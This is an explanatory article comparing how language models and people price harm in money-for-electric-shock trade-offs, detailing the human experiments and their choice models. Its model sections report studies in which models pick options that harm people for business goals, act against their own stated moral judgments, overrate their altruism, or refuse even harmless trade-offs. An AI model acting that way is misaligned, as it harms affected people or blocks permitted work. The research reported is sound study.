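# How much money for how much pain: language models compared with human harm-aversion experiments

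## What does it mean to put a price on harm, and why ask a language model?

Harm-aversion experiments are laboratory studies in which people trade money against pain. A participant might have to choose between £10 with ten painful electric shocks and £8 with five. Whoever takes the £10 accepts five more shocks for £2 more, which comes to 40p a shock. That single choice reveals fairly little, since a person who takes a shock for 40p might also have taken it for 5p. So the experimenter changes the sums and asks again. Suppose that ten shocks always pay £10, that the pay for five shocks varies, and that the participant faces each pair ten times. The results (invented here for illustration) might look like this:

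| Pay with five shocks | Extra money per extra shock | Times the participant chose ten shocks |
|---|---|---|
| £9.00 | 20p | 0 of 10 |
| £8.50 | 30p | 2 of 10 |
| £8.00 | 40p | 5 of 10 |
| £7.50 | 50p | 9 of 10 |
| £7.00 | 60p | 10 of 10 |

This participant always refuses the extra shocks at 20p each, always accepts them at 60p, and accepts them half the time at 40p. The *indifference point* is the offer at which the chance of accepting is 50 percent. The *price of harm* is the money per unit of harm at that point, so this participant's price is 40p per shock. Yu, Siegel and Crockett (2018), in *Modeling Morality in 3‐D*, describe such a figure as an exchange rate between money and pain. Because the rate is a ratio, a high one can mean either that the person minds the pain a great deal or that they care little about the money.

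In *Harm to others outweighs harm to self in moral decision making*, Crockett, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2014) gave people choices of this kind. In each pair of participants, a decider chose between sums of money that came with different numbers of shocks. The shocks went either to the decider or to an anonymous receiver, but the decider always got the money. The University of Oxford's news release on the experiment, *Most people would rather profit by harming themselves instead of others*, gives the example of seven shocks for £10 or ten shocks for £15.

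A price for harm can be what someone would pay to remove it or what they would have to be paid to add it. Someone who faces ten shocks and gives up £1 to reduce them to five shows a *willingness to pay to remove harm* of 20p a shock. Someone who faces five and requires £1.50 to accept ten shows a *compensation demanded to add harm* of 30p a shock. These were the average figures for shocks to oneself in the 2014 experiment, so on average people asked 50% more to take on a shock than they would pay to remove one. To compare a model's price with a human price, we therefore need to know whether each was for removing harm or adding it.

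The *self-other asymmetry* is any difference between the price a decider puts on harm to themselves and on harm to another person. If a decider wants 30p to take an extra shock and 50p to give a stranger one, the asymmetry is 20p a shock in the stranger's favour. A decider who charged more for their own shocks would show the opposite asymmetry. Psychologists call it *hyperaltruism* when the stranger's shocks have the higher price, as they did on average in 2014.

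A language model is a program that continues text. Given a prompt, it calculates a probability for every possible next *token* (a word or a piece of one) and picks one. People now let such programs make decisions that involve trade-offs between comfort, safety and money. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, point out that a person who delegates decisions cannot state in advance how to settle every trade-off. A traveller may ask for a cheap journey without saying how many hours they would wait on a cold platform to save £10, which leaves the model to decide by its own default.

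Researchers have measured such defaults for other goods. In *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?*, Reusens, Goethals and colleagues (2026) had models choose between hotel rooms and worked out how much money each feature was worth to them. The larger models' values made sense, though they were generally higher than a human reference. *Utility Engineering* (2025) used pairwise choices to calculate exchange rates between human lives, and found that GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, valued lives in the United States below lives in China, and lives in China below lives in Pakistan. An advantage of studying pain is that people have made the same trade in the laboratory, with real shocks and real money.

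### How researchers get a language model to choose

In *Cash or Comfort?*, Cedro, Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues (2025) told six models that they were assisting a user who was taking part in a social science experiment. The prompt described electric shocks as painful but not dangerous and measured them on a scale where 100 percent was the most the user would tolerate. It then offered the user a sum of money for a shock of a given percentage. The model had to accept or decline on the user's behalf by answering only "Yes" or "No".

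A model can answer the same prompt differently each time, so the team ran each prompt five times and recorded the share of acceptances. They did this for a range of sums between €0.10 and €1,000 and fitted an S-shaped (logistic) curve to the answers. The indifference point is the sum at which the curve crosses 50 percent. They took the 50 percent rule from *Can LLMs make trade-offs involving stipulated pain and pleasure states?* (Keeling, Street and colleagues, 2024), which ran each prompt 50 times in a game that set points against pain.

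Sometimes the curve never crosses, as with Mixtral 8x22B, one of the six models, which turned down every sum on offer for a shock at half the user's tolerance. This is a *floor effect*, where the model gives the same extreme answer whatever the offer. The experimenter learns only that Mixtral's price, if it has one, is above €1,000.

For models whose inner workings are open to inspection, researchers can skip the repeated sampling and read the probability of each answer directly. The model gives every token a score, $u$. In a choice between A and B, leaving all other tokens aside, the chance of A is

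$$P(A)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(u_A-u_B)/\tau}}$$

where $\tau$, the *temperature*, sets how much randomness the sampling allows. Buchanan and Foster show that the rule by which a model picks tokens is mathematically the same as the random utility model, which economists have long fitted to human choices. One consequence matters for prices. When the two scores are equal, the chance is one half at any temperature. Changing the temperature makes acceptance rise more or less steeply around the indifference point, but it leaves the point itself where it was. For commercial models whose developers keep the scores private, Buchanan and Foster estimate the same quantities from repeated answers, as one would with human participants.

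Reading the first token is quick, but it captures an answer before the model has written out any reasoning. Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Do large language models rank moral values?*, acknowledge that models may reach other conclusions if they can elaborate first. They also found a more basic problem when they showed five models many pairs of moral violations (cruelty and disloyalty, for example), asked which was worse, and then swapped the order. In 26 of 30 comparisons, the swap changed the model's ranking or made a consistent ranking appear or vanish. Reusens and colleagues had similar trouble with smaller models, some of which kept picking the first hotel room whatever it offered. The fitted numbers even implied a preference for paying more.

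The usual remedy is to present every offer in both orders and average the answers, but averaging can also mislead. When Wasson and colleagues pooled all their data, four of the five models seemed to share a neat moral ranking, with physical cruelty or something similar at the top. For three of those four, the pooled ranking matched none of the rankings from the separate sets of questions. A price averaged over many prompts could likewise be one the model never acts on. The average is of little use without the spread of prices across orders and wordings.

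Two stages of training shape these scores. In pretraining, a model learns to predict an enormous body of text, most of it written by people and some of it about pain, money and obligation. In post-training, developers adjust the model to be helpful and to avoid causing harm. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) compared models before and after post-training. The internal activity of all seven pretrained models already distinguished five kinds of moral concern, such as care and fairness, and post-training altered these distinctions.

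The effect of post-training depends on the developer. *Whose Norms?* (2026) tested models on conflicts between a person's own preferences and the norms of a culture. Post-training moved Meta's Llama towards allowing the preference, but moved DeepSeek and Mistral towards the norm. Finding a human-like price of harm in one model is therefore weak evidence about another model with a different training history.

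### Why a price and not a verdict

A model's answer to whether it is wrong to hurt people for money is a poor guide to its choices. Asking that question would be far simpler, but most models would presumably say yes.

*Do Large Language Models Walk Their Talk?* (2025) had 24 models rate their own altruism and then make forced choices. The ratings averaged 77.5 percent of the way up the scale, but the models took the altruistic option only 65.6 percent of the time. A model's rating did not reliably predict its choices, though a moderate link could have gone undetected with only 24 models. *Principled Under Pressure* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) compared judgment and action more closely by giving a model the same scenario in two separate conversations. In one, the model was an onlooker who had to name the right option, and in the other it was the person who had to act. In one example, a hospital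 employee can falsify waiting times to save three jobs, including the employee's own. OLMo-3-7B-Instruct, a small open model, took the action it had judged wrong in about one in five of the scenarios that passed the screening. The gap again depended on post-training, since Meta's version of Llama 3.1 also acted against its own judgments, while Tulu 3, which another developer built from the same pretrained model, showed no detectable gap.

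People's hypothetical choices can also differ from their real ones. In *What we say and what we do*, FeldmanHall, Mobbs and colleagues (2012) studied people who could keep money by letting someone else receive shocks. They found that self-interest influenced choices more when the money and shocks were real than when participants only imagined them. This is one reason psychologists used real shocks.

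*ManagerBench* (Simhi, Herzig and colleagues, 2025) provides the clearest case for a graded measure. It cast models as managers choosing between an option that met a business goal but harmed people and a safe option that fell short of the goal. When asked directly about harm, the models gave assessments that agreed with human ones, but their choices varied widely. Qwen-3-8B took the safe option 7 percent of the time and Claude Sonnet 4 took it 96 percent of the time. Asking the models only whether an option was harmful would have missed nearly all of that difference.

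Simhi and colleagues also varied the harm, which reached 5 or 15 percent of the people affected, and the benefit, which was 10 or 50 percent. Every model became more cautious when more people could be hurt. But the size of the benefit made hardly any difference for GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, the most cautious models tested. The test used only two levels of benefit, so these models might still respond to a larger increase. Even so, their behavior differs from that of a person who refuses a shock at 20p and takes it at 60p.

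Refusing to hurt anyone at any price is a coherent moral position, and one might welcome it in a machine. But it is hard to distinguish from a general reluctance to pick anything that sounds bad. Simhi and colleagues included scenarios in which the only damage was to cheap, replaceable objects such as furniture. Claude Sonnet 4 chose the business goal in only 13 percent of these, so concern for people cannot fully explain its 96 percent result.

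The UAB Reporter (2026) describes a paper in which Joshua May, a philosopher at the University of Alabama at Birmingham, and coauthors including Google DeepMind researchers distinguish moral *performance* from moral *competence*. Performance means producing appropriate answers, and competence means producing them because of the considerations that matter morally. To test for competence, they propose changing the details of a question one at a time, some morally relevant and some not, and watching which changes affect the answer. A pain-for-money experiment suits this test well because the number of shocks and the sum of money ought to matter, but whether the painful option comes first ought not to.

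A model's answer to a single question can also differ from the choices it makes over repeated trials. Zhang, Yu and Liu (2026), in *TPvG*, gave eleven models a text version of an experiment in which a participant can spend money to reduce another person's shocks. The models kept £0.36 on average when asked once what they would do, but £7.28 when they decided trial by trial. Anyone who saw only the one-off answers would conclude that these models put almost no value on money when someone else's pain was at stake.

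### The two questions

Comparing models with people raises two questions. The first is whether models put a similar price on harm, starting to accept shocks at roughly the same sums as people do. The second is whether models show a similar self-other asymmetry, requiring more money for a stranger's pain than for the chooser's own.

A model could match human price levels without matching the human ratio between self and other, or vice versa. In the 2014 experiment, the average compensation was 30p for a shock to oneself and 50p for a shock to a stranger. A model whose answers were £30 and £50 would reproduce that ratio, but its prices would be a hundred times too high. If its answers were 40p in both cases, they would be close to human prices but show no asymmetry.

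Of the two, the asymmetry is much harder to test, because a language model has no body to shock. An experimenter has to choose a stand-in for the model's own pain. It could be the pain of the user for whom the model acts, as in *Cash or Comfort?*, or *stipulated pain*, which a prompt tells the model it will undergo although nothing physical will happen.

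## How do the shock experiments turn choices into a price?

In the human experiments, the harm to oneself is an actual shock, which every decider has felt before choosing. Crockett and colleagues introduced the task in 2014 with 80 pairs of people. *Dissociable Effects of Serotonin and Dopamine on the Valuation of Harm* (Crockett, Siegel and colleagues, 2015) used it to test whether two drugs that act on the brain's chemical messengers would change the price people put on shocks. The analysis covered 175 deciders, about half of whom had taken a placebo.

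### What happens in a session

Each session involves two people, who arrive at different times and go to separate rooms without seeing each other. A draw makes one of them the decider and the other the receiver. The decider makes all the choices in private, knowing that they will stay secret from the receiver and, in 2015, from the experimenters too. The decider therefore can't earn gratitude or a good reputation by sparing the receiver, and need not fear revenge for taking the money. Some people may still give up money because they would think worse of themselves if they kept it, and their price includes that motive.

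The experimenters set the shock strength separately for each person. In 2015 they found the person's pain threshold with shocks to the left wrist, then chose a shock that was mildly painful but tolerable. If everyone had received the same current, a high price might have meant only that the decider was unusually sensitive to electricity. Deciders in 2014 also knew that the receiver's shocks would be at the receiver's own threshold, so they had no reason to think the stranger's shocks would be physically milder or harsher than their own.

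The shocks go to the decider in half of the choices and to the receiver in the other half, but the decider always keeps the money, so the two halves differ only in who feels the pain. If the receiver were paid as well as shocked, a choice would mix the decider's view of the stranger's pain with their view of the stranger's income. The task cannot show whether people would take shocks to earn money for somebody else. Volz, Welborn and Gobel (2017) studied that question in *Harm to self outweighs benefit to others in moral decision making*.

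Each choice also has a default. In the 2015 version, the screen showed two options and highlighted the top one, which took effect if the decider did nothing for six seconds. Pressing a key switched to the other. On half of the trials, switching brought more money and more shocks, and on the other half it brought less money and fewer shocks. This design distinguishes impulsive key presses from indifference to pain, because someone who presses keys on impulse will add shocks on some trials and remove them on others, whereas someone who cares little about pain will end up with the more painful option on both kinds. The two kinds of trial also give the two prices from the previous section, one for adding harm and one for removing it.

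Nobody receives any shocks or money until all the choices have been made. The computer then picks one trial, and the experimenters carry out whatever the decider chose on it. This avoids delivering shocks between choices, which might make deciders more or less sensitive to pain and so affect their later choices. Because any trial could be the one picked, a decider does best to treat each as real. Each trial has only a small chance of being picked, 1 in 172 in the 2015 version, so some people may answer carelessly. But carelessness should affect choices about their own shocks and a stranger's alike, so it would not by itself make a stranger's shocks seem to have a higher price.

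The price measures aversion to harming someone else only if the decider believes that the receiver exists. A person who suspects that the other room is empty will accept little money for the stranger's shocks. In the 2015 study, the draw only "ostensibly" gave the two participants different roles, and the team excluded ten people who either doubted that there was a real receiver or did not find the shocks unpleasant. *Hypocritical blame is associated with reduced prosocial motivation* (Contreras-Huerta, Yu and colleagues, 2025) used a confederate, someone working with the experimenters, as the receiver. The human price therefore partly reflects what people have been led to believe, although the shocks they receive themselves are real.

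### Choosing the offers

Each decider faced 150 to 160 choices in 2014 and 172 in 2015. The experimenters needed that many because they did not know beforehand whether a person's price was 5p or £5. They learned little from offers far from that price, since almost anyone would take £15 for one extra shock.

Siegel, van der Plas and colleagues (2022), in *A computational account of how individuals resolve the dilemma of dirty money*, describe one way to cover the range. They began with 102 imaginary deciders, spread evenly from one who would accept any number of shocks for profit to one who would refuse almost any sum. For each one, a computer generated 1,000 random combinations of extra shocks (between 1 and 20) and extra money (between 10p and £19.90), and kept the combination closest to that decider's indifference point. This gave 102 offers, each a near toss-up for one of the imaginary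 deciders. The real deciders saw the whole set twice, once with the shocks going to themselves and once to the stranger, so a difference in their choices between the two could not come from the offers.

Offers in this procedure can only range from half a penny per shock (10p for twenty shocks) to £19.90 for a single shock. A person who turned down every offer would produce a floor effect, as Mixtral did.

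Contreras-Huerta and colleagues designed their offers so that the number of extra shocks and the amount of extra money were almost uncorrelated. If larger sums had always come with more shocks, it would have been hard to tell whether a decider was responding to the money or to the pain. The researchers also included a few trials in which the more painful option paid less. Hardly any attentive participant should choose that option, so these trials identify inattentive participants.

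### The choice model

One could estimate a price by plotting acceptances against the money per shock, as in the invented table of the previous section. Crockett and colleagues instead fitted a model that uses all of a person's choices at once. Let $\Delta m$ be the change in money if the decider switches from the default to the alternative, and $\Delta s$ the change in shocks. Both are positive when switching adds harm and negative when it removes harm. The value of switching is

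$$\Delta V=(1-\kappa)\,L_m\,\Delta m-\kappa\,L_s\,\Delta s$$

Here $\kappa$ (kappa) is *harm aversion*, the weight given to shocks in the decision, and $1-\kappa$ is the weight given to money. A decider with a kappa of 0 accepts any number of shocks to increase the profit. As kappa approaches 1, the decider gives up ever larger sums to avoid a single shock. Each person has two values, $\kappa_{self}$ for trials in which they would get the shocks and $\kappa_{other}$ for trials in which the receiver would. Yu and colleagues recount that when Crockett and colleagues compared several models in 2014, a model with these two separate values described the choices best.

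The two $L$ terms bring in *loss aversion*, $\lambda$ (lambda), the factor by which a change for the worse counts for more than an equal change for the better:

- $L_m$ is $\lambda$ when switching lowers the money, and 1 otherwise.
- $L_s$ is $\lambda$ when switching raises the number of shocks, and 1 otherwise.

A lambda of 1.2 gives 20 percent more weight to whatever gets worse when the person switches from the default. That is the extra shocks on trials where switching adds harm, and the money given up on trials where switching removes harm. In both cases, a lambda above 1 makes switching less attractive.

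People do not always choose the option with the higher value, especially when the two are close. A *softmax* rule turns the value of switching into a probability:

$$P(\text{switch})=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta\,\Delta V}}$$

This is the same S-shaped curve that describes a language model's choice between two tokens, with $\beta$ (beta) in place of $1/\tau$. Beta measures *choice consistency*. If the value of switching is 0.2, a decider with a beta of 5 switches 73 percent of the time, and one with a beta of 20 switches 98 percent of the time.

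In the 2015 paper the consistency parameter has a different letter, gamma, and the rule has a further term, $\varepsilon$, for slips that have nothing to do with the offer, such as a lapse of attention:

$$P(\text{switch})=\frac{1-2\varepsilon}{1+e^{-\beta\,\Delta V}}+\varepsilon$$

With an $\varepsilon$ of 0.03, a decider would take even a very bad offer 3 times in 100. Like temperature in a language model, $\beta$ and $\varepsilon$ do not change the indifference point, so an erratic person and a steady one can have the same price, but finding the erratic person's price takes more choices.

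A computer fits the model to each decider separately by searching for the parameter values that make that person's choices most probable. The fitted model predicted 84 percent of choices correctly in the first of the two drug experiments and 85 percent in the second, compared with the 50 percent expected from tossing a coin. Even a perfect model would score below 100 percent, because an offer close to a person's indifference point is nearly a toss-up. I would not read the percentages as the model's accuracy on new choices, because the team estimated the parameters from the deciders' choices across the task.

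Separate parameters help to show why a price changed. Compared with placebo, citalopram, an antidepressant that increases serotonin activity, raised the price of a shock from 35p to 60p for the decider's own shocks and from 44p to 73p for a stranger's. It more likely did this by increasing the weight people put on harm itself than by making the shocks hurt more or making people more reluctant to depart from the default, because Crockett and colleagues found no detectable change in pain thresholds or in lambda.

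### From the model to pence per shock

At the indifference point the value of switching is zero. When switching adds harm, both changes are positive and lambda multiplies the shocks:

$$(1-\kappa)\,\Delta m=\kappa\,\lambda\,\Delta s$$

Dividing by the number of shocks and by $1-\kappa$ gives the compensation demanded per shock:

$$\frac{\Delta m}{\Delta s}=\frac{\lambda\,\kappa}{1-\kappa}$$

When switching removes harm, lambda multiplies the money instead. Writing the sizes of the two reductions without their minus signs, the decider is indifferent when $(1-\kappa)\,\lambda\,|\Delta m|=\kappa\,|\Delta s|$, so the payment to remove a shock is

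$$\frac{|\Delta m|}{|\Delta s|}=\frac{\kappa}{\lambda\,(1-\kappa)}$$

The two prices are equal if lambda is 1, and they differ more as lambda grows. Dividing the first by the second gives $\lambda^2$, and multiplying them gives $\left(\kappa/(1-\kappa)\right)^2$, so a pair of prices is enough to calculate lambda and kappa.

In 2014 deciders demanded 50p on average to add a shock for a stranger and paid 40p to remove one. The ratio is 1.25, and its square root gives a lambda of about 1.12. The product, in pounds, is 0.50 × 0.40 = 0.20, with a square root of 0.447. So $\kappa/(1-\kappa)$ is 0.447, and kappa is 0.447/1.447, or about 0.31. The same steps for the decider's own shocks complete the table:

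| Who gets the shocks | Demanded to add one | Paid to remove one | Lambda | Kappa (money in pounds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stranger | 50p | 40p | 1.12 | 0.31 |
| Decider | 30p | 20p | 1.22 | 0.20 |

An offer of three extra shocks for £1.20 pays 40p a shock. With these values and a beta of 5 (an invented figure), a decider would accept it 77 percent of the time if the shocks were for themselves and 26 percent of the time if they were for a stranger.

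The kappas and lambdas in the table are illustrative values calculated from group averages, not the values that Crockett and colleagues fitted. The model has a single lambda for each person, but the averages give slightly different ones for self and other. The discrepancy is small, since a shared lambda of 1.17 would give prices of 52p and 38p for the stranger and 29p and 21p for the decider, all within about 2p of the real averages.

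Averaging causes a larger discrepancy. Imagine two deciders with a lambda of 1, one with a kappa of 0.1 and the other with a kappa of 0.5. Their prices are 11p and £1, which average 56p. But their average kappa is 0.3, which corresponds to a price of 43p. So neither a group's average price nor its average kappa can be calculated from the other without knowing how people vary.

Some later versions of the task have no default. Siegel and colleagues put the options on the left and right of the screen and deciders had to pick one, so neither option was marked as a change for the worse. *Oxytocin restores context-specific hyperaltruistic preference* (Zhang, Ni and Li, 2025) also uses a model without lambda. Without lambda, there is just one price, $\kappa/(1-\kappa)$, which lies between the compensation people demand for a shock and the amount they would pay to remove one. For the 2014 averages,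 it would be about 45p for a stranger's shock and 24p for one's own. Comparing such a price with the 50p from 2014 could make people look less averse to harm when only the screen layout had changed.

The formulas also assume that every shock has the same price. PsyPost's *Most people would rather harm themselves than others for profit* (2014), a reprint of a University College London release, makes this assumption when it multiplies the average price per shock by twenty. It goes from 50p for one shock to a stranger to £10 for twenty, and from 30p for one shock to oneself to £6 for twenty.

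A decider might not have a single price per shock. Suppose someone wants 40p for each shock to a stranger and another 60p for agreeing to hurt a stranger at all. One shock would cost £1, but ten would cost £4.60, or 46p each. Siegel and colleagues tested a related possibility, that people already lean towards refusing before they see the amounts. They used data from 28 people who learned who would get the shocks before the amounts appeared, and modelled both what people chose and how long each choice took. Who would get the shocks changed how people weighed the money and the shocks, rather than simply adding a fixed bias against the painful option. That supports treating the answer as a price, though it does not show that the twentieth shock costs the same as the first.

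### Why kappa depends on the currency

Kappa looks like a pure number, but its value depends on the unit of money. The model adds an amount of money to a number of shocks, and £1 enters the sum as 1 if the unit is the pound and as 100 if it is the penny. To describe the same person in pence, $\kappa/(1-\kappa)$ has to be 100 times as large. Here are the illustrative kappas from 2014 in three units, with an exchange rate of ten yuan to the pound for simplicity:

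| Unit of money | Kappa for self | Kappa for other | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pounds | 0.20 | 0.31 | 0.11 |
| Yuan | 0.71 | 0.82 | 0.11 |
| Pence | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.02 |

Every row describes the same person, who wants 50p (five yuan) to give a stranger a shock and 30p to take one. Lambda is also the same in every row because it is a ratio. But a reader who saw only the kappas might conclude that the person in the bottom row cared about almost nothing except pain and barely distinguished between their own pain and a stranger's.

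This matters because Crockett and colleagues compute hyperaltruism as $\kappa_{other}-\kappa_{self}$. The currency affects the size of that difference but not its sign. The sign can therefore show whether people require more money for a stranger's shocks or their own, but a gap of 0.11 in one country and 0.02 in another could describe identical behaviour. Prices converted to a common currency avoid this problem, as does the ratio of the price for a stranger's shocks to the price for one's own.

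Refitting the model in another unit can still shift the estimated prices a little. With one beta for both self and other trials, the steepness of the acceptance curve in money terms depends on $1-\kappa$. In pounds, the illustrative kappas make the curve for a stranger's shocks about 14 percent shallower than the curve for one's own, while in pence they would make it about 44 percent shallower. The two versions therefore predict slightly different behaviour, and fitting them may give slightly different prices. Using a separate beta for each kind of trial avoids this.

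Papers also define kappa differently. In *Inferences about moral character moderate the impact of consequences on blame*, Siegel, Crockett and Dolan (2017) calculated the value of switching as $\Delta m-\kappa\,\Delta s$. Here kappa can be any positive number and is itself the price per shock. With money in pounds, a kappa of 0.4 means 40p per shock in this form, but 67p in the weighted form with a lambda of 1.

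Comparing the prices requires converting the unit of harm as well as the money. In the laboratory, that unit is one mildly painful shock at the person's own threshold, whereas in *Cash or Comfort?* it was a percentage of the most pain the user would tolerate. To compare a model's price for half of that tolerance with 30p or 50p a shock, we need to know how many mild shocks people would find equally bad.

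## Do people charge more to hurt a stranger than to hurt themselves?

On average, people charge more to hurt a stranger than to hurt themselves, as long as the person choosing is also the one who profits. In the 2014 experiment by Crockett and colleagues, deciders gave up 20p for each shock they spared themselves and 40p for each shock they spared the stranger. No option carried more than twenty shocks, so at these rates deciders would give up at most £4 to spare themselves and £8 to spare the stranger. Crockett and colleagues ran two studies, with 80 pairs of people in all, and report that most deciders gave up more money to prevent the stranger's pain than their own.

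The size of the gap depends on whether people are paying to remove shocks or being paid to add them. In *A shocking result*, a digest for the British Psychological Society, Fradera (2014) writes that people needed about twice the payment to increase a stranger's pain as to increase their own. Averages published by the University of Oxford show that people would pay twice as much to remove a stranger's shocks as their own, but asked for only two thirds more to add shocks for a stranger than for themselves.

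Crockett contrasted the result with theories in which people care about others, but never more than about themselves. The deciders were not unusually generous in other ways. At the end of the session, they donated an average of 20 percent of their winnings to charity, in line with earlier research. Deciders with more psychopathic traits accepted more shocks for the stranger, but also more for themselves.

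### How firm is the gap?

Crockett and colleagues found a smaller gap in their next paper, published in 2015. Its two drug experiments each included a placebo group that took no active drug, so its choices amount to a repeat of the 2014 task. Harm aversion was higher for the stranger in both groups (46 people, p = 0.043; 43 people, p = 0.023), though the first result only just met the conventional threshold of 0.05. People in the first group priced a shock at 35p for themselves and 44p for a stranger. Overall, people would pay about 10p more per shock to spare the stranger than to spare themselves, half the gap of 2014.

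The change seems to have come mostly from the price people put on their own pain. Without loss aversion, the 2014 averages correspond to about 24p for one's own shock and 45p for a stranger's. Between the two papers, the price for a stranger's shock hardly changed, while the price for one's own rose by nearly half. This comparison is only suggestive because the two sets of figures come from different calculations, but it shows how the gap could change even if people treated strangers the same.

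The gap also appears when nobody gets a shock. In *Prosocial Behavior Is Associated With Transdiagnostic Markers of Affective Sensitivity* (2020), Contreras-Huerta, Lockwood and colleagues asked people online to imagine the experiment, with shocks about as painful as an injection at the doctor's. They told participants that no one would receive a shock and that the choices would not affect their pay. In the first study, 113 people chose the less painful option in 46 percent of trials when the shocks were for a stranger and in 37 percent when the shocks were for themselves. The average kappa was 0.45 for the stranger and 0.37 for themselves.

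A second study with 212 people gave a weaker result. Participants chose the less painful option in 42 percent of the stranger's trials and 37 percent of their own, a statistically significant difference. Average kappa was 0.41 for the stranger and 0.36 for themselves, but that difference was not significant (p = 0.10). A person with exactly the average kappas would charge 1.4 times as much for a stranger's shock as for their own in the first study and 1.2 times as much in the second. These ratios don't depend on the unit of money, so we can compare them with the 1.3 of the first placebo group and the 1.7 to 2 from 2014.

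This online version is the closest human counterpart to what a language model does, because the participants knew they were only answering questions. If anything, the gap online was on the small side compared with the laboratory. A larger one might have been expected, because FeldmanHall and colleagues found that people can be more self-interested when the money and shocks are real.

Two other laboratories have found the gap in person. Volz and colleagues, in Santa Barbara, offered 63 people money to take shocks of varying strength. Participants accepted fewer offers when a stranger would take the shock than when they would take it themselves. Zhang and colleagues, at Peking University, tested 80 students with offers that varied the number of shocks, as Crockett's team had done. Each student had rated the shock 7 on a scale where 10 was intolerable. They also chose the less painful option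 more often for the stranger, but only when they were earning money.

These experiments measured the gap differently. One way to compare their results is to divide each average gap by its standard deviation, which measures how much the gap varies from person to person. The published test statistics and the number of participants are enough to calculate this ratio. If the gaps follow a bell curve, the ratio also gives a rough estimate of how many people put the higher price on the stranger's pain.

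| Experiment | Deciders | Gap in standard deviations | Implied share charging more for the stranger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crockett and colleagues, 2015, first placebo group | 46 | 0.31 | 62% |
| Crockett and colleagues, 2015, second placebo group | 43 | 0.36 | 64% |
| Volz and colleagues | 63 | 0.40 | 66% |
| Zhang and colleagues, first study, earning money | 80 | 0.46 | 68% |
| Zhang and colleagues, second study, placebo, earning money | 46 | 0.45 | 67% |

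Probably about two in three people charge more to hurt a stranger than to hurt themselves. The rest charge the same for both or more for their own pain, though some of them may only appear to because their choices were erratic.

An experiment could easily miss a gap of this size. If the true gap were 0.3 standard deviations, researchers would need about 90 deciders for an 80 percent chance of detecting it, and none of the samples in the table is that large. All five experiments detected it, which suggests either that the true gap is nearer 0.4 or that some experiments that missed it were never published in a journal.

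A large preregistered replication, in which researchers publish their plan before collecting data, would help settle this, but none with real shocks seems to exist. The closest is the second study from Peking. The team preregistered it for 60 men but stopped at 46, having concluded from earlier experiments with the same drug that about 45 would be enough. Zhang and colleagues added an explanation of the change to the paper after a reviewer objected that it had none. The closest result to a failed replication is the kappa result in the larger online study, but even there participants' choices showed the gap. The direction of the effect therefore looks fairly secure, but estimates of how much more people charge for a stranger's shock range from about 20 to 100 percent.

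### Why would a stranger's shocks cost more?

Charging more to shock a stranger doesn't by itself show that people find a stranger's pain worse than their own, because the price reflects how bad the shock seems relative to how much they value the money. Suppose someone charges 30p for their own shock and 60p for a stranger's. They may consider the stranger's shock twice as bad, or they may consider the two shocks equally bad but feel that a pound earned by hurting someone else is worth only 50p. Yu and colleagues point out that kappa alone cannot distinguish these explanations.

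Neuroscience News' *Ill Gotten Gains Are Worth Less in the Brain* (2017) describes how Crockett's team tried to separate the two possibilities by scanning the deciders' brains in 28 pairs of people as they made their choices. The striatum, a structure deep in the brain that responds to how valuable an option is, responded less to money from shocking the stranger than to money from shocking themselves. The difference was greatest in the deciders who were least willing to profit from the stranger's pain.

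The insula and the anterior cingulate cortex, two brain regions that respond to pain, were active when deciders considered shocks to themselves and, less strongly, shocks to the stranger. But Crockett reports in Scientific American's *Why We Forgo Self-Interest for Others' Sake* that the people with the strongest brain responses to others' pain were no less likely to shock someone for money. On this account, people turn the money down because it has lost some of its appeal.

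The scans covered 28 deciders, few enough that a real link between pain responses and choices could easily have gone undetected. The direction of cause is also unclear, because a person who has already decided to refuse might stop caring about the sum on offer, which would reduce the response in the striatum.

Zhang and colleagues estimated separately how much the money and the shocks affected each person's choices. When students were earning money, both estimates differed between self and stranger, and the number of shocks mattered more when the stranger would receive them. This fits the idea that people give a stranger's pain more weight, and it is hard to explain if only the value of the money had changed.

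In one of the Santa Barbara conditions, the stranger received the money as well as the shocks, so the decider could not feel guilty about profiting from them. If that guilt were the only reason people charge more to hurt a stranger, deciders should have been more willing to accept in this condition. Volz and colleagues detected no difference from the condition in which deciders kept the money, but the p-value was 0.06, so there may be one. People also tend to care less about a stranger's income than about their own, which would make them less willing to accept, so the two effects may have cancelled out.

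Another explanation, which Crockett and colleagues discuss in the 2015 paper, is uncertainty. People know how bad a shock is for them but can only guess how bad it is for someone else. A decider might charge 30p for their own shock and think a stranger's is equally likely to be worth 10p or 50p. The average is still 30p, but a cautious decider who gives the worse case three quarters of the weight would charge 40p (a quarter of 10p plus three quarters of 50p). They could do this without caring more about the stranger than about themselves, if they worried about causing pain the stranger can't bear. Matching the shocks to each person's threshold reduces the uncertainty, but the decider still doesn't know how quickly ten or twenty shocks become intolerable to someone else.

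The evidence for this is how long people took to decide. Deciders took longer when the shocks were for the stranger, and those who slowed down more also had a larger gap between the two prices. The correlation was 0.29 in one of the 2015 experiments and 0.27 in the other. Levodopa, a drug that raises dopamine levels, reduced both the slowing and the gap. The slowing could reflect either uncertainty or feeling torn, since people tend to hesitate in both cases.

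The timings from Santa Barbara make it less likely that uncertainty about a stranger's pain slowed participants down. Participants were quickest when they would get both the money and the shocks, and slower by about the same amount in all three conditions that involved someone else. In one of those, the participant took the shocks and the stranger took the money, so the participant didn't have to guess how much the stranger would suffer. Participants may have slowed down just because they had to think about a second person.

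People may also expect to feel guilty, or imagine being blamed. In *Anticipation of guilt for everyday moral transgressions*, participants read short scenarios in which pursuing a personal goal harmed either another person or themselves. They rated the two kinds as equally upsetting, but expected much more guilt after harming someone else. If people add the expected guilt to the badness of the pain, they would charge more to shock a stranger even when they count the pain itself equally. The participants did not trade the harm against money, so the study does not measure how much the guilt would add to the price.

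The scanner study also linked these choices to blame. Part of the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, was most active when a decider could inflict a lot of pain for very little profit. In a follow-up, participants judged those same choices to be the most blameworthy. When people refused the money, this region also communicated more with the striatum. Crockett interprets this to mean that the brain simulates how others would blame us and values the money less as a result, even though the choice is secret. Guilt and tainted money would then be parts of one process, in which expected blame makes the money less appealing.

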